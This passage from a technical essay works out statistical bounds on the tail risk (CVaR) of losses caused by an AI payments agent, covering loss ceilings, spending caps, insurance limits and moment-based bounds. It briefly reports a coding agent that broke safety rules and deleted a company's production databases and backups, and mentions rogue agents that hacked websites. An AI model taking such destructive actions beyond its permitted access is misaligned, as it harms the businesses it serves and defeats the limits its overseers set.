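Now consider an agent that loses B with probability ε and otherwise loses nothing. If ε is at most 1−β, the worst 1−β of tasks includes every loss of B, so the CVaR is εB/(1−β). A sample from this agent contains only zeros with probability (1−ε)ⁿ. If u were less than εB/(1−β), every such sample would lead to a certificate that is too low, and a valid rule allows that with probability at most δ. So u must be at least εB/(1−β) for every ε that makes (1−ε)ⁿ larger than δ, which means every ε below 1−δ^(1/n). Raising ε to that limit gives

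u ≥ (1 − δ^(1/n)) × B / (1−β),

as long as the right-hand side is below B. If it is not, u must be at least B. The argument is the earlier contamination proof with the huge loss M held at B.

For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, 1−δ^(1/n) is 0.00299, and dividing by 0.05 gives 0.0598. The same argument works for the mean without the division.

| Ceiling B | Lowest certificate for the mean | Lowest certificate for the 95% CVaR | Certificate for the 95% quantile |
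|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $30 | $600 | $0 |
| $1 million | $3,000 | $60,000 | $0 |
| $1 billion | $3 million | $60 million | $0 |

A simple method achieves these figures. If none of the 1,000 tasks has a loss, the binomial calculation shows with 95% confidence that at most 0.299% of all tasks have one. No task loses more than B, so the CVaR is at most 0.00299 × B / 0.05. No method can give a tighter bound from a sample with no losses.

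The method also works when some test losses are positive. With 95% confidence, at most 0.299% of tasks lose more than the largest test loss, so the CVaR is at most that loss plus 0.0598 times the difference between B and that loss. In the developer's actual results, where the largest loss was $400, a ceiling of $2 million again gives a certificate of about $120,000. If a rule's certificate never falls when a test loss rises, then its certificate for any sample is at least the perfect-sample figure.

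A randomized rule can sometimes report less, but not often. Setting ε to 0.001, as in the contamination proof, shows that after a perfect test, a valid rule reports less than 2% of B at most 13.6% of the time.

With 58 or fewer tasks, the CVaR certificate can't be below B, so the developer learns nothing from testing. 58 is also the largest sample size that gives no finite bound on the 95% quantile. At 59 tasks, a perfect test lowers the quantile certificate to $0, but the lowest possible CVaR certificate is still 99% of B.

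### How many perfect tests a target requires

For large n, 1−δ^(1/n) is close to ln(1/δ)/n. To certify a CVaR no higher than some target, the developer therefore needs about

n = B × ln(1/δ) / ((1−β) × target)

losses, all of them zero. The table uses a target of $10,000 and 95% confidence.

| Ceiling B | Perfect tests for the mean | For the 95% CVaR | For the 99% CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 300 | 6,000 | 30,000 |
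| $50 million | 15,000 | 300,000 | 1.5 million |
| $1 billion | 300,000 | 6 million | 30 million |
| $20 billion | 6 million | 120 million | 600 million |

The number of tests needed depends less on the confidence level than on the ceiling. Going from 95% to 99% confidence raises it from 6 million to about 9.2 million for a $1 billion ceiling, because it grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ. A ceiling ten times as high needs ten times as many tests.

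The agent also has to be much safer than the target to have a good chance of passing. If it loses $1 billion on one task in 2 million and nothing on the rest, its 95% CVaR is exactly $10,000. In 6 million tests it would cause three such losses on average, and it would have only a 5% chance of causing none. An agent ten times as safe, with a CVaR of $1,000, would have about a 74% chance of causing none.

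If the sample contains one $1 billion loss, the exact binomial bound needs about 9.5 million tests to reach the same target. Bates and colleagues recommend always using this bound for losses with only two possible values.

These numbers look very different from Bates and colleagues' guidance that 1,000 to 10,000 calibration points are usually enough for their own methods. They call a sample large enough when the upper bound is within 10% of the true mean loss. For losses between 0 and 1, this took about 1,000 points when the target was 0.1 and about 10,000 when it was 0.001, the strictest target they considered. A mean of $10,000 under a $1 billion ceiling is 0.00001 on that scale, a hundred times smaller than their strictest target. With a $10 million ceiling, it would be 0.001, and their guidance would apply.

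### A ceiling set too low

A high ceiling makes the certified CVaR large, so a developer has a reason to choose a low one. If one task in a thousand in the severe distribution lost $1 billion instead of $2 million, the 95% CVaR would be about $20 million. But 37% of samples of 1,000 tasks would contain no $1 billion loss, and a developer who used the largest loss in such a sample as the ceiling would certify a CVaR of $40.

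A ceiling chosen in advance can fail in the same way. Suppose the developer assumes no task can lose more than $1 million. In the 37% of samples without a $1 billion loss, the certificate is about $60,000. In the other 63%, the developer sees a $1 billion loss and knows the assumption was wrong.

Rarer losses are harder to catch. If the agent loses $1 billion on only one task in 100,000, its CVaR is still about $200,000, but 99% of samples contain no such loss. With those samples, the developer would report about $60,000 and see no sign of a problem. That figure would be a correct certificate for the loss clipped at $1 million, but the developer would have wrongly labelled it as a certificate for the whole loss.

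Yeh and colleagues take this kind of shortcut in a published battery experiment, where they control the CVaR of trading losses over 24 hours. The setting λ runs from 0 to 1 and scales how much the battery trades. They set the ceiling B(λ) to 100λ because unscaled losses stayed below 100 in their training and validation data. The CVaR on test data stayed below its target at every level they tried, which suggests that 100 was high enough for those data. But a price spike larger than any in the records could produce a loss above 100, and their guarantee would not cover it.

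The battery's physical limits and the market's price rules could provide a better ceiling. Given its capacity and charging limits in the experiment, the battery can buy at most about 5.9 units of energy in a day. If the market's rules kept prices between 0 and 1,000 per unit, the trading loss could not exceed 5,900λ. That is 59 times the paper's ceiling, so the controller would have to trade more cautiously to stay within the same CVaR target. If prices could be negative, the battery could also lose money by selling, so the developer would need a lower limit on prices too.

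### Ceilings from the definition of the loss

The safest ceiling is one that follows from how the developer defines the loss. Yeh and colleagues use one in their other experiment, where the loss is the fraction of polyp pixels that a model misses in a medical image, so it cannot exceed 1. After 1,000 images without a missed pixel, a developer could certify that the model misses at most 6% of polyp pixels on average in the worst 5% of images. Most of the experiments in earlier sections also used fractions, so the researchers never had to justify a choice of B.

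Other measures of error have no built-in maximum. Bates and colleagues give the example of the distance between the true answer and the nearest answer in a predicted set. If both answers must lie inside a photograph, this distance can't exceed the photograph's diagonal, but it may have no maximum if the model is predicting a price.

A fraction is easy to bound partly because it leaves out how much each error matters. Missing every pixel of a small polyp counts the same as missing every pixel of a large one, even if the consequences for the patients differ. To account for consequences, someone has to assign numbers to them. In an illustration with brain scans, Bates and colleagues assign a loss of 100 to failing to list a stroke as a possible diagnosis and 0.1 to failing to list "normal". The maximum of 100 is certain because they chose it, but testing cannot settle whether missing a stroke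 is really a thousand times as bad as missing "normal".

### Physical totals

Even a loss defined without a maximum has some physical limit. An epidemic can't kill more people than are alive, and a flood can't cover more land than there is. *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena* (Taleb and Cirillo, 2015) lists many such limits, including the energy available to an earthquake and the size of the planet for environmental damage.

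They are interested in losses whose tails look like power laws with an infinite mean, which a loss with a ceiling cannot have. The usual methods for fitting tails assume that there is no ceiling, so Taleb and Cirillo first stretch the data until the ceiling disappears:

1. Choose a lower limit L and a ceiling H from knowledge of the subject, such as the size of the world population.
2. Replace each loss Y with Z = L − H × ln((H−Y)/(H−L)). This hardly changes losses far below H, but it moves H itself to infinity.
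3. Fit a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for the tail of a distribution, to the values of Z above some threshold. Its tail falls like a power law with an index that the data determine.
4. Reverse the transformation and calculate the mean of Y. They call the result the *shadow mean*, because it is not directly visible in the data.

*Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) applied the method to 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. It set the maximum, H, at 7.7 billion, the world population at the time. The transformation turns the highest recorded death tolls, around 150 million, into about 151.5 million. It would turn a toll of 3.85 billion, half of H, into 5.3 billion.

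A third of the epidemics killed more than 200,000 people. The fitted tail index for those is about 0.6, and a power law with that index and no ceiling has an infinite mean. With the ceiling, Cirillo and Taleb report a shadow mean of 20.1 million deaths for these larger epidemics, compared with a sample average of 13.9 million. For all 72 epidemics, they estimate a mean of 7 million, compared with a sample average of 4.9 million.

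Suppose, generously, that the 72 epidemics were independent draws from today's distribution. With a ceiling of 7.7 billion deaths, a 95% certificate for the mean could not be below about 314 million deaths per epidemic, even if all the recorded tolls had been tiny. That is 45 times the estimate of 7 million. The two calculations differ in what they assume about unobserved tolls. The certificate has to allow for a 4% chance that an epidemic kills everyone, because 72 epidemics are too few to rule that out. The fitted tail makes a toll near the ceiling far less likely, because it assumes that the power law continues smoothly beyond the largest recorded tolls.

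Because of that assumption, the estimate also depends much less on the ceiling. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, used the same method on 565 armed conflicts, with death tolls scaled up to today's population. For conflicts above a threshold of 145,000 deaths, the shadow mean was 36.9 million, about twice the sample average, with a ceiling of 7.2 billion. Raising the ceiling by 25%, to 9 billion, raised the shadow mean by 9%, to 40.4 million, while the lowest possible certificate would have risen by the full 25%.

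The shadow mean is a sensible estimate if the tail keeps its shape, but data below 150 million deaths cannot confirm that it does. Cirillo and Taleb point out that a tail with a distant ceiling is practically indistinguishable from one without a ceiling until losses get close to it. When they changed each death toll in their epidemic data by up to 20% and deleted up to seven epidemics at a time, the fitted tail index stayed below 1. Errors in the historical record therefore probably don't matter much, but these checks do not test the shape of the tail beyond the record. *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020) fits a truncated log-normal distribution to the same epidemics alongside the power law. A log-normal has a finite mean even without a ceiling.

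The past may also be a poor guide to the largest possible losses. In their work on wars, Cirillo and Taleb argue that a Roman war could not have reached Australia, while people now have the technology to kill everyone.

#### Does a distant ceiling help?

In his part of *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, Cirillo argues for physical ceilings. He reasons that no war can kill more than the whole population, so the mean and every higher moment of the death toll must be finite, "even if difficult to estimate". On this view, a model with an infinite mean mistakenly ignores what people already know about the subject.

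Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, accept that the amount of money in the world is finite, but they defend models with an infinite mean because such models often fit the data better. They argue that an analyst can always make the mean finite by adding a bound, but the results may then vary or mislead.

For example, a power-law loss that is at least $1 and exceeds x with probability x^(−0.8) has an infinite mean. Taleb and Cirillo discuss three ways to impose a ceiling on such a loss. The analyst can remove all losses above the ceiling and rescale the remaining probabilities, use the logarithmic transformation, or count every larger loss as equal to the ceiling.

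| Ceiling | Mean after cutting off and rescaling | Mean with the logarithmic transformation | Mean after moving larger losses to the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $59 | $69 | $75 |
| $1 billion | $248 | $286 | $311 |

The choice of method changes the mean by about a quarter, while the choice of assumed maximum changes it by a factor of four. Without a good reason to prefer a maximum of $1 billion to one of $1 million, an analyst has little basis for reporting any of these means.

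If losses have a physical ceiling, the impossibility proof no longer applies, but the resulting certificates can still be very weak. With the world population of 7.7 billion as the ceiling on deaths, 1,000 harmless test tasks could not certify a mean below 23 million deaths per task. Certifying a mean of one death per task would take about 23 billion harmless tests.

Measuring losses in money gives similar results. World output is on the order of $100 trillion a year, and if that is the assumed maximum loss, the lowest CVaR certificate from 1,000 tasks is $6 trillion. The actual loss could be higher, because a disaster could destroy wealth that took decades to build and reduce output for years afterwards. A developer who wants a useful certificate needs a much lower maximum, and usually has to create it.

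### Spending caps and other enforced limits

The payments agent's developer can create a ceiling by having the payment system reject any transfer above a set amount. Suppose the limit is $5,000, each task involves one payment, and a task can't lose more than its payment. Applied to the developer's test results, the simple method from the start of this section then gives a CVaR certificate of about $675.

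The ceiling has to apply to the same unit as the loss. If one task can involve 40 payments of up to $5,000 each, the ceiling per task is $200,000, and the certificate rises to about $12,000. Capping the agent's total spending per task would bring it back down.

A cap on payments also limits only the money that passes through the payment system. If the agent fails to pay a supplier, the supplier might stop deliveries, and the customer might lose far more than the invoice amount. An agent with access to other systems can also cause losses that have nothing to do with payments. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026), an opinion piece, describes a coding agent that deleted the production databases of the company PocketOS in nine seconds in April 2026. The agent used an access token with more permissions than it needed, and it also destroyed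 the backups, leaving only a three-month-old copy.

No spending cap would have limited that loss. A recent backup that the agent had no permission to touch would have reduced most of it to the cost of restoring the data and redoing the work done since the backup. Any ceiling on an agent's losses has to cover everything the agent can reach.

The agent also must not be able to get around the limit. A developer can put a spending rule in the agent's instructions and test how often the agent follows it, but the instructions do not stop a payment. The PocketOS agent broke safety rules when it deleted the data. A limit enforced by the bank is stronger evidence for a ceiling than one enforced by the agent, but it covers only the accounts that the bank controls. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report, mentions rogue agents that have hacked into websites,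 and a cap on an agent's own account does not limit that kind of damage.

### Insurance limits and liability caps

Contracts also set maximum losses. An insurance policy limits what the insurer pays, and a supplier's contract may cap what the supplier owes if its product fails. These limits bound the payer's loss, but the victim's loss can be larger.

In an invented case, an AI agent can cause up to $1 billion of harm in one task. An insurer pays the first $50 million, the company that runs the agent can pay another $200 million before going bankrupt, and the victims bear the rest. After 1,000 perfect tests, the lowest 95% CVaR certificates are as follows.

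| Who bears the loss | Most they can lose | Lowest CVaR certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer | $50 million | $3 million |
| Company | $200 million | $12 million |
| Victims | $750 million | $45 million |
| Everyone together | $1 billion | $60 million |

The three certificates add up to the $60 million for the whole loss, because the lowest certificate is proportional to the ceiling. The insurer can certify a much smaller figure only because the contract leaves the rest of the loss to others. An insurer would need about 300,000 perfect tests to get a CVaR certificate of $10,000, while a regulator would need 6 million to get the same certificate for all the harm.

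The $50 million limit is realistic for the insurer. Hindustan Times reports that the reinsurer Munich Re offers a policy for errors by AI models with limits of up to that amount. Insurers who specialise in AI told the newspaper that the largest AI companies may be building up liabilities of tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. The head of one AI insurer said that these companies would buy billions of dollars of cover, but that nobody sells it. Insurers often set the terms of AI policies by running simulated tests of how often a model makes mistakes. An insurer may learn enough about its own risk from such tests if the policy has a $50 million limit, but the victims of a $10 billion accident would learn very little from them.

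An insurance policy's limit for AI claims can be much lower than its overall limit. Infosecurity Magazine gives the example of a $5 million cyber insurance policy that pays at most $500,000 for an AI claim. With that ceiling, 1,000 perfect tests would let the insurer certify a CVaR of about $30,000. If the customer lost $5 million, the insurer would still lose only $500,000, and someone else would bear the other $4.5 million.

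An exclusion reduces the insurer's maximum loss to zero for any claim it applies to. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American market, published optional forms that exclude harm from generative AI from general liability policies. According to National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers*, one form excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, while a narrower form excludes only personal and advertising injury. The insurer Berkley has gone further with wording that excludes any claim arising from the "actual or alleged use" of AI by anyone. An insurer can certify a CVaR of $0 for excluded claims without testing the agent, even though the exclusion does not make the agent any less dangerous.

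Not all insurers have moved in this direction. *"A-Eye" On Coverage* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Jones Day, says that many traditional policies still cover losses involving AI, and that some cyber insurers have added wording that explicitly includes them. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that the insurer AIG asked regulators for permission to use exclusions but said it had "no plans to implement" them. The insurance broker Marsh has told insurers that excluding AI would be a backward step, and that it will recommend clients look elsewhere if an insurer insists on it.

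A ceiling from a contract also depends on how a court reads the contract. National Law Review notes that some exclusions define AI so broadly that they could cover predictive text, which lets a policyholder argue that the wording is ambiguous. Courts resolve ambiguity against the insurer. An insurer that relies on an exclusion to cap its loss at zero could therefore have to pay up to the policy limit, and it could not detect this risk by testing the AI on sample tasks.

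Even without a contract, a company's loss has a ceiling, because the company cannot pay more than it has. Lawyers call a company *judgment-proof* if it cannot afford to compensate its victims in full. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) examines whether the leading AI companies would be judgment-proof if a court found them liable for about $20 billion, an amount insurers could feasibly cover fully or mostly. With a $20 billion ceiling, 1,000 perfect tests cannot certify a CVaR below about $1.2 billion. A poorer company would have a lower ceiling, so it could certify a smaller loss for itself, although the harm would be the same. The lower ceiling would also give it less reason to be careful.

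Some proposals would have others pay what the responsible company can't. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes residual liability, in which the rest of the AI industry would compensate victims after a catastrophe bankrupts the company responsible. It also suggests catastrophe bonds, which pass part of an insurer's risk to investors. Both would move losses from the victims' row of the table to other rows. The total would stay at $60 million unless the new payers also required limits on what the agents can do.

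A limit on each claim does not limit the total of many claims. Taleb and Cirillo note that a reinsurer may hold many capped contracts on the same source of risk, and that each new contract raises its maximum loss. AI makes this more likely because many businesses rely on the same few models. An executive at the insurance broker Aon, quoted by AI Central, believes that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but perhaps not thousands of simultaneous claims from a failure in one widely used model. If an insurer sells 10,000 policies with a limit of $500,000 each and one faulty model update triggers a full payout on each, it owes $5 billion. A certificate from 1,000 independent test tasks, all run before the update, would not cover that loss, even if it used the correct ceiling for each policy.

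## Which other assumptions can replace the maximum?

A developer who cannot cap the payments agent's losses can still certify CVaR under a different assumption. The contamination proof works because a loss M can grow as fast as its probability ε shrinks, so the proof fails under any assumption that makes εM approach zero as ε does.

A limit on the average squared loss can replace the maximum. It allows losses of any size but requires larger ones to be rarer. A loss of M with probability ε adds εM² to the average squared loss. If that average cannot exceed V, then M is at most √(V/ε), so the loss's contribution to the average loss, εM, is at most √(Vε), which shrinks to zero as ε does.

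### A known moment

The p-th moment of a loss is E[X^p], the average of its p-th power. Suppose the developer knows a number V that this moment does not exceed, for some p above 1. For non-negative losses,

CVaR ≤ (V/(1−β))^(1/p).

The proof starts from CVaR as the average of the quantiles over the worst 1−β of outcomes. For p above 1, the p-th power of an average is at most the average of the p-th powers (Jensen's inequality), so

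CVaR^p ≤ 1/(1−β) × ∫ (F⁻¹(u))^p du, with u running from β to 1.

The same integral over all levels from 0 to 1 equals E[X^p]. Leaving out the levels below β cannot increase it, because no loss is negative. The right-hand side is therefore at most V/(1−β), and taking the p-th root gives the bound.

Suppose the developer knows that the average squared loss is at most 1,000,000, so the root-mean-square loss is at most $1,000. Then, even without running any tests, the developer knows that the 95% CVaR is at most $1,000 × √20, or about $4,472.

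If the developer knows limits on the mean μ and the standard deviation σ, a similar bound is

CVaR ≤ μ + σ√(β/(1−β)),

which is μ + 4.36σ at β = 0.95. To prove it, let A be 1 on the worst 5% of tasks and 0 on the rest, splitting ties where necessary. The covariance of X and A is (1−β)(CVaR − μ). A covariance never exceeds the product of the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of A is √(β(1−β)). Dividing by 1−β gives the formula. With a mean of at most $10 and a standard deviation of at most $500, CVaR is at most about $2,190.

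The two sides are equal only when the worst 5% of tasks all lose the same amount and the other 95% all lose another. In the severe distribution, where one task in a thousand loses $2 million, the standard deviation is about $63,200. The formula gives about $277,500, about seven times the true CVaR of $40,039.

### What testing adds to a known moment

As with a ceiling on losses, the certified bound cannot fall below a certain minimum, even if the test shows no losses. Suppose an agent loses M with probability ε and nothing otherwise, where M is the largest loss the moment bound allows, so εM^p = V. Its CVaR is V^(1/p) × ε^(1−1/p)/(1−β). After 1,000 tasks without a loss, the developer cannot rule out any ε below 0.299%, so no valid rule can report less than this formula gives at ε = 0.299%. If the root-mean-square loss is at most $1,000, this minimum is $1,094.

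The simple method used earlier with a ceiling comes close to this minimum on the developer's actual data. It allows for up to 0.299% of tasks losing more than $400, the largest test loss. Under the moment bound, those tasks add at most $1,094 to CVaR, and the rest of the worst 5% adds at most $376, so the certificate is $1,470.

One outlier would ruin this method, because it treats most of the tail as if it cost as much as the largest test loss. A method based on the average holds up better. Eshima, Esposito and Paudice (2026), in *A One-Sided McDiarmid-Type Inequality for Heavy Tails via Reverse KL Tensorization*, prove a general inequality that gives such a bound for any p above 1 and up to 2. For a non-negative variable Z whose p-th moment is at most V, with probability at least 1−δ,

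E[Z] ≤ sample average + V^(1/p) × ( p/(p−1) × ln(1/δ)/n )^((p−1)/p).

They credit Gholamali Aminian with proving this case earlier in 2026. Their own result extends it to many other functions of independent data.

The inequality bounds a mean, and the minimum form of CVaR turns that bound into a CVaR certificate. The developer fixes t before testing and takes Z to be the excess (X−t)₊, whose p-th moment is no larger than that of X. CVaR is then at most t plus 1/(1−β) times the bound on E[Z]. With t = $40, p = 2 and a root-mean-square loss of at most $1,000, the margin on the mean is $77, which adds $1,548 to the certificate. The 38 losses above $40 exceed it by at most $360 each, which adds at most another $274. The certificate is therefore at most $1,862. If the largest loss had been $100,000 instead of $400, the certificate would be at most $3,854, while the simple method would give about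 $95,000.

The plain average works here, even though heavy tails usually make sample averages unreliable. When the average of heavy-tailed data is far off, the cause is usually a single extreme observation, which Eshima and colleagues call a "big jump". For losses, that observation pushes the average up, which makes an upper bound too cautious but not wrong.

The proof uses this directly. For u ≥ 0 and p between 1 and 2, e^(−u) is at most 1 − u + u^p/p. Setting u = λZ for a positive λ and averaging gives

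E[e^(−λZ)] ≤ exp( −λE[Z] + λ^p V/p ).

e^(−λZ) stays between 0 and 1 however large Z is, so a huge loss cannot make the left-hand side grow without bound. Multiplying this bound over n independent losses, applying Markov's inequality and choosing the best λ gives the margin.

The table shows how much p matters. In each row with a moment, the developer knows that (E[X^p])^(1/p) is at most $1,000. In the columns for 1,000 tests, every test loss is zero and t = 0.

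| What the developer knows | CVaR bound before testing | Lowest possible certificate after 1,000 tests | Certificate from the average | Tests needed to halve the certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling of $1,000 | $1,000 | $60 | – | 2 times as many |
| p = 2 | $4,472 | $1,094 | $1,548 | 4 times |
| p = 1.5 | $7,368 | $2,882 | $4,158 | 8 times |
| p = 1.25 | $10,986 | $6,255 | $8,632 | 32 times |
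| p = 1.1 | $15,232 | $11,791 | $14,665 | 2,048 times |

After a perfect test on a large sample, the certificate from the average is at most about 45% above the lowest possible one, so a better inequality could not improve it much. The slow progress in the lower rows comes from the assumption. A power-law loss with tail index a has a finite p-th moment only for p below a, so a developer who expects a tail index of 1.2 has to use the rows near the bottom of the table.

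### Truncated averages and medians of averages

Other methods reduce the effect of extreme losses on the estimate. The truncated estimator in *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation* averages the worst losses in the sample but leaves out the i-th loss if it exceeds

Bᵢ = ( V × i / ln(1/δ) )^(1/p).

With V = 1,000,000, p = 2 and δ = 0.05, the first task's loss counts only if it is at most $578, and the thousandth task's only if it is at most $18,270.

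The cutoff B grows with n because it balances two errors. Leaving out losses above B lowers the mean by at most V/B^(p−1), which shrinks as B rises. The sampling error from the remaining losses includes a term proportional to B × ln(1/δ)/n, which grows with B. The two are equal when B is (Vn/ln(1/δ))^(1/p), and both then shrink like n^(−(1−1/p)), the rate used in the last column of the table. Clipping at a fixed T needs no moment assumption, but more data never removes the error that clipping introduces.

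Truncation does not yet give the developer a CVaR certificate. For the payments agent, the explicit part of the paper's error margin is about $5,470, which is more than the $4,472 bound on CVaR that the moment assumption implies without any testing. The margin also includes a term that depends on the density of losses near the 95% quantile, which the developer does not know. This term arises because the quantile is estimated from the same data, so fixing t in advance removes it.

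Unknown constants matter less for the paper's own application, choosing the one with the lowest CVaR from several options. Its algorithm tests all the options, drops the one with the highest estimated CVaR, and repeats until one is left. The algorithm for light-tailed losses runs without the constants, and the probability of a wrong choice falls exponentially with the number of tests. A developer could use it to choose between agents even if they couldn't certify any of them.

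The *median-of-means* estimator divides the losses into K equal blocks, averages each block and takes the median of the averages. A single very large loss affects only one block, so it barely moves the median. Eshima and colleagues also bound this estimator's error, using at least 21 blocks at δ = 0.05. With 25 blocks of 40 losses and a root-mean-square loss of at most $1,000, the margin on the mean is $263, compared with $77 for the plain average.

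Both margins protect against an estimate that is too low. The plain average has the smaller margin, but a rare large loss can raise its certificate a lot. If a sample from the severe distribution contains one $2 million loss, that loss adds $40,000 to a CVaR certificate based on the average and almost nothing to one based on the median. The median-based certificate is still valid if its margin uses a correct moment, which for this distribution is a root-mean-square loss of about $63,200.

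### A known ratio of standard deviation to mean

The *coefficient of variation*, c, is the standard deviation divided by the mean. It has no units, so a developer can assume a limit on it without naming any amount in dollars. Bates and colleagues use such a limit for unbounded losses, through an inequality due to Pinelis and Utev. If the true mean is R, the probability that the sample average is at most r × R, for r between 0 and 1, is no more than

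exp( −n/(c²+1) × (1 − r + r ln r) ).

The upper bound on the mean is the largest R for which this is at least δ. For 1,000 tasks, c = 3 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 1.31 times the sample average. If the agent's average test loss is $5, its mean loss is at most $6.53. The standard deviation is then at most three times $6.53, or $19.59, and μ + 4.36σ gives a CVaR of at most $92.

This certificate is far below the others because its assumption is much stronger than it looks. For a non-negative loss with a positive mean, at least a fraction 1/(c²+1) of tasks must have some loss. With c = 3, that is one task in ten. An agent that fails once in a million tasks and otherwise loses nothing has a c of about 1,000, so the assumption excludes it, however small the loss. For the same reason, 1,000 tests without a loss would give a certificate of $0.

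In the severe distribution, c is 31.5. The bound is finite only if n is above (c²+1) × ln(1/δ), or about 2,984 tasks here. A developer who assumed the correct c and tested 1,000 tasks would get no finite bound.

Bates and colleagues tested the inequality on simulated losses from gamma, squared-t and log-normal distributions, using a lighter-tailed and a heavier-tailed version of each, scaled to a mean of 1. The target was 90% confidence. The usual normal approximation came close to it for the lighter tails but failed far too often for the heavier ones. The Pinelis–Utev bound met the target in every case but was much looser, especially in small samples. Bates and colleagues recommend this bound unless the losses seem light-tailed and the sample is moderately large.

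But they estimated c from each sample, while the theorem requires a known limit on c. One of their heavier-tailed distributions, the square of a t variable with four degrees of freedom, has infinite variance, so no limit on c would have been correct. The bound still did well there, which supports using it as a rule of thumb, but the theorem does not guarantee that result. With the severe distribution, a bound that uses an estimated c can fail. In the 37% of samples with no $2 million loss, the developer would estimate c at about 3 and bound the mean at about $5, although the true mean is $2,004.

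### A known kurtosis

Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, divided by the fourth power of the standard deviation. Rare, extreme values make it large. *Can we have it all?* assumes that kurtosis is at most a known number K. It then widens the usual normal interval for a mean enough to cover the error of the normal approximation at the actual sample size n. One bound on that error is 0.469 × K^(3/4)/√n.

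The paper suggests K = 9 as a reasonable choice because it covers many textbook distributions, including the normal, uniform and logistic, and Student's t with at least five degrees of freedom. The exponential distribution has a kurtosis of exactly 9. With K = 9 and one of the paper's standard settings, the interval from 1,000 observations is the whole real line at both 90% and 95% confidence. A sample of 5,000 gives a finite interval at 90% but not at 95%, and 10,000 is just enough for 95%. In simulations with exponential data, 90% confidence intervals contained the mean 98.1% of the time at n = 5,000 and 92.0% at n = 200,000.

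For CVaR, K = 9 is always too low. The developer needs the mean of the excess over t, and that excess is zero on at least 95% of tasks if t is at or above the 95% quantile. Any non-constant variable that is zero that often has a kurtosis of at least 18. The kurtosis is much higher if a catastrophe accounts for most of the excess, and it is about 1,000 for the severe distribution.

If K is estimated from the sample, the interval loses its guarantee at finite n, as the paper acknowledges. The paper suggests multiplying the estimate by 1 + m/√n, for some constant m, as a practical precaution. But in a sample from the severe distribution with no $2 million loss, the estimated kurtosis would be about 8, and no modest factor would raise it to the true value.

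### Light tails

A loss is *sub-Gaussian* with parameter σ if E[e^(λX)] is at most exp(λμ + λ²σ²/2) for every λ. Its tail then falls at least as fast as that of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the inequality need only hold for λ between −1/b and 1/b, the loss is *sub-exponential*, and its tail can fall more slowly, at an exponential rate.

Replacing the p-th power with an exponential in the earlier proof gives a CVaR bound for sub-Gaussian losses:

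CVaR ≤ μ + σ√(2 ln(1/(1−β))),

or μ + 2.45σ at β = 0.95. The sample average bounds μ to within 0.077σ for 1,000 tasks. With σ = $100 and an average test loss of $5, the certificate is about $258. For a sub-exponential loss with σ = $100 and b = $200, the same argument gives μ + $624.

These assumptions are nearly as strong as assuming a maximum loss. With σ = $100, the sub-Gaussian condition implies that a loss at least $1,000 above the mean has a probability below 2 × 10⁻²². Someone who can justify that figure can probably justify a maximum too. Conversely, any loss between 0 and B is sub-Gaussian with σ = B/2, but the CVaR bound from that σ is larger than B.

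Kolla, Prashanth and colleagues (2018), in *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk*, were among the first to seek error bounds for the usual CVaR estimate when losses have no maximum. They assumed sub-Gaussian or sub-exponential losses for CVaR, but their quantile results needed no condition on the tail. A certificate has to guard against a CVaR estimate that is too low, and their CVaR results limit only the chance that it is too high.

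Kolla and colleagues' main CVaR results also rest on conditions that no loss can meet. For the sub-Gaussian case, they require the β-quantile to lie more than σ√(2 ln(1/(1−β))) above the mean. But the sub-Gaussian condition implies that a loss reaches that far above the mean with probability less than 1−β, whereas a continuously distributed loss reaches its β-quantile with probability exactly 1−β. The requirement for the sub-exponential case fails for the same reason.

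*Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation* drops these conditions and bounds errors in both directions. Its bound for light tails contains a constant that depends on the unknown distribution, so it shows how quickly the estimate improves with more data, but the developer can't use it to calculate a number to report.

### Fitting the tail

Extreme value theory, which engineers and insurers use to estimate rare floods and large claims, extends the tail beyond the data. For a wide class of distributions, the excess over a high enough threshold approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution, under which

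P(excess > y) = (1 + y/(a s))^(−a).

Here s is a scale and a is the tail index. (This form is for heavy tails. Others cover exponential tails and tails with an end point.) The analyst picks a threshold u, fits a and s to the losses above it, and calculates CVaR from the fitted curve. If q is the β-quantile and u is no higher than q, then for a above 1,

CVaR = (a q + a s − u)/(a − 1).

When u equals q, this simplifies to q + s × a/(a−1).

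For the payments agent, suppose that u and q are both $40 and the fit gives s = $50. For each value of a, the table shows the CVaR and how many of the 38 losses over $40 would exceed $400 according to the fitted curve.

| Tail index a | Predicted losses above $400 | 95% CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.4 | $102.50 |
| 2 | 1.8 | $140 |
| 1.5 | 2.7 | $190 |
| 1.1 | 4.1 | $590 |
| 1.01 | 4.6 | $5,090 |
| 1 | 4.6 | infinite |

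Between a = 1.1 and a = 1.01, CVaR rises more than eightfold, but the predicted number of losses above $400 rises only from 4.1 to 4.6, which is too small a difference to distinguish these curves with a sample of 38.

The uncertainty is large even when the estimate of a is well above 1. With k losses over the threshold, the standard error of the estimate of 1/a is approximately (1 + 1/a)/√k. For an estimate of a = 2 from 38 losses, a 95% interval for 1/a runs from about 0.02 to 0.98. If s stays at $50, CVaR could range from $91 to about $2,200. If the estimate of a were below about 1.9, the range for CVaR would have no finite upper end. With ten times as many losses over the threshold and an estimate of a = 2, the upper end for CVaR would fall to about $180.

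More data helps only if the tail keeps the shape of the fitted curve. The theorem behind the method describes a limit as the threshold rises, so the developer can't use it to check whether $40 is high enough. If one task in 100,000 also lost $5 billion, as in the contamination example, 99% of samples would still give the same fitted curve, but the true CVaR would be about $1 million higher. An interval from the fitted tail is therefore valid for losses that follow the model, but it is not a distribution-free certificate.

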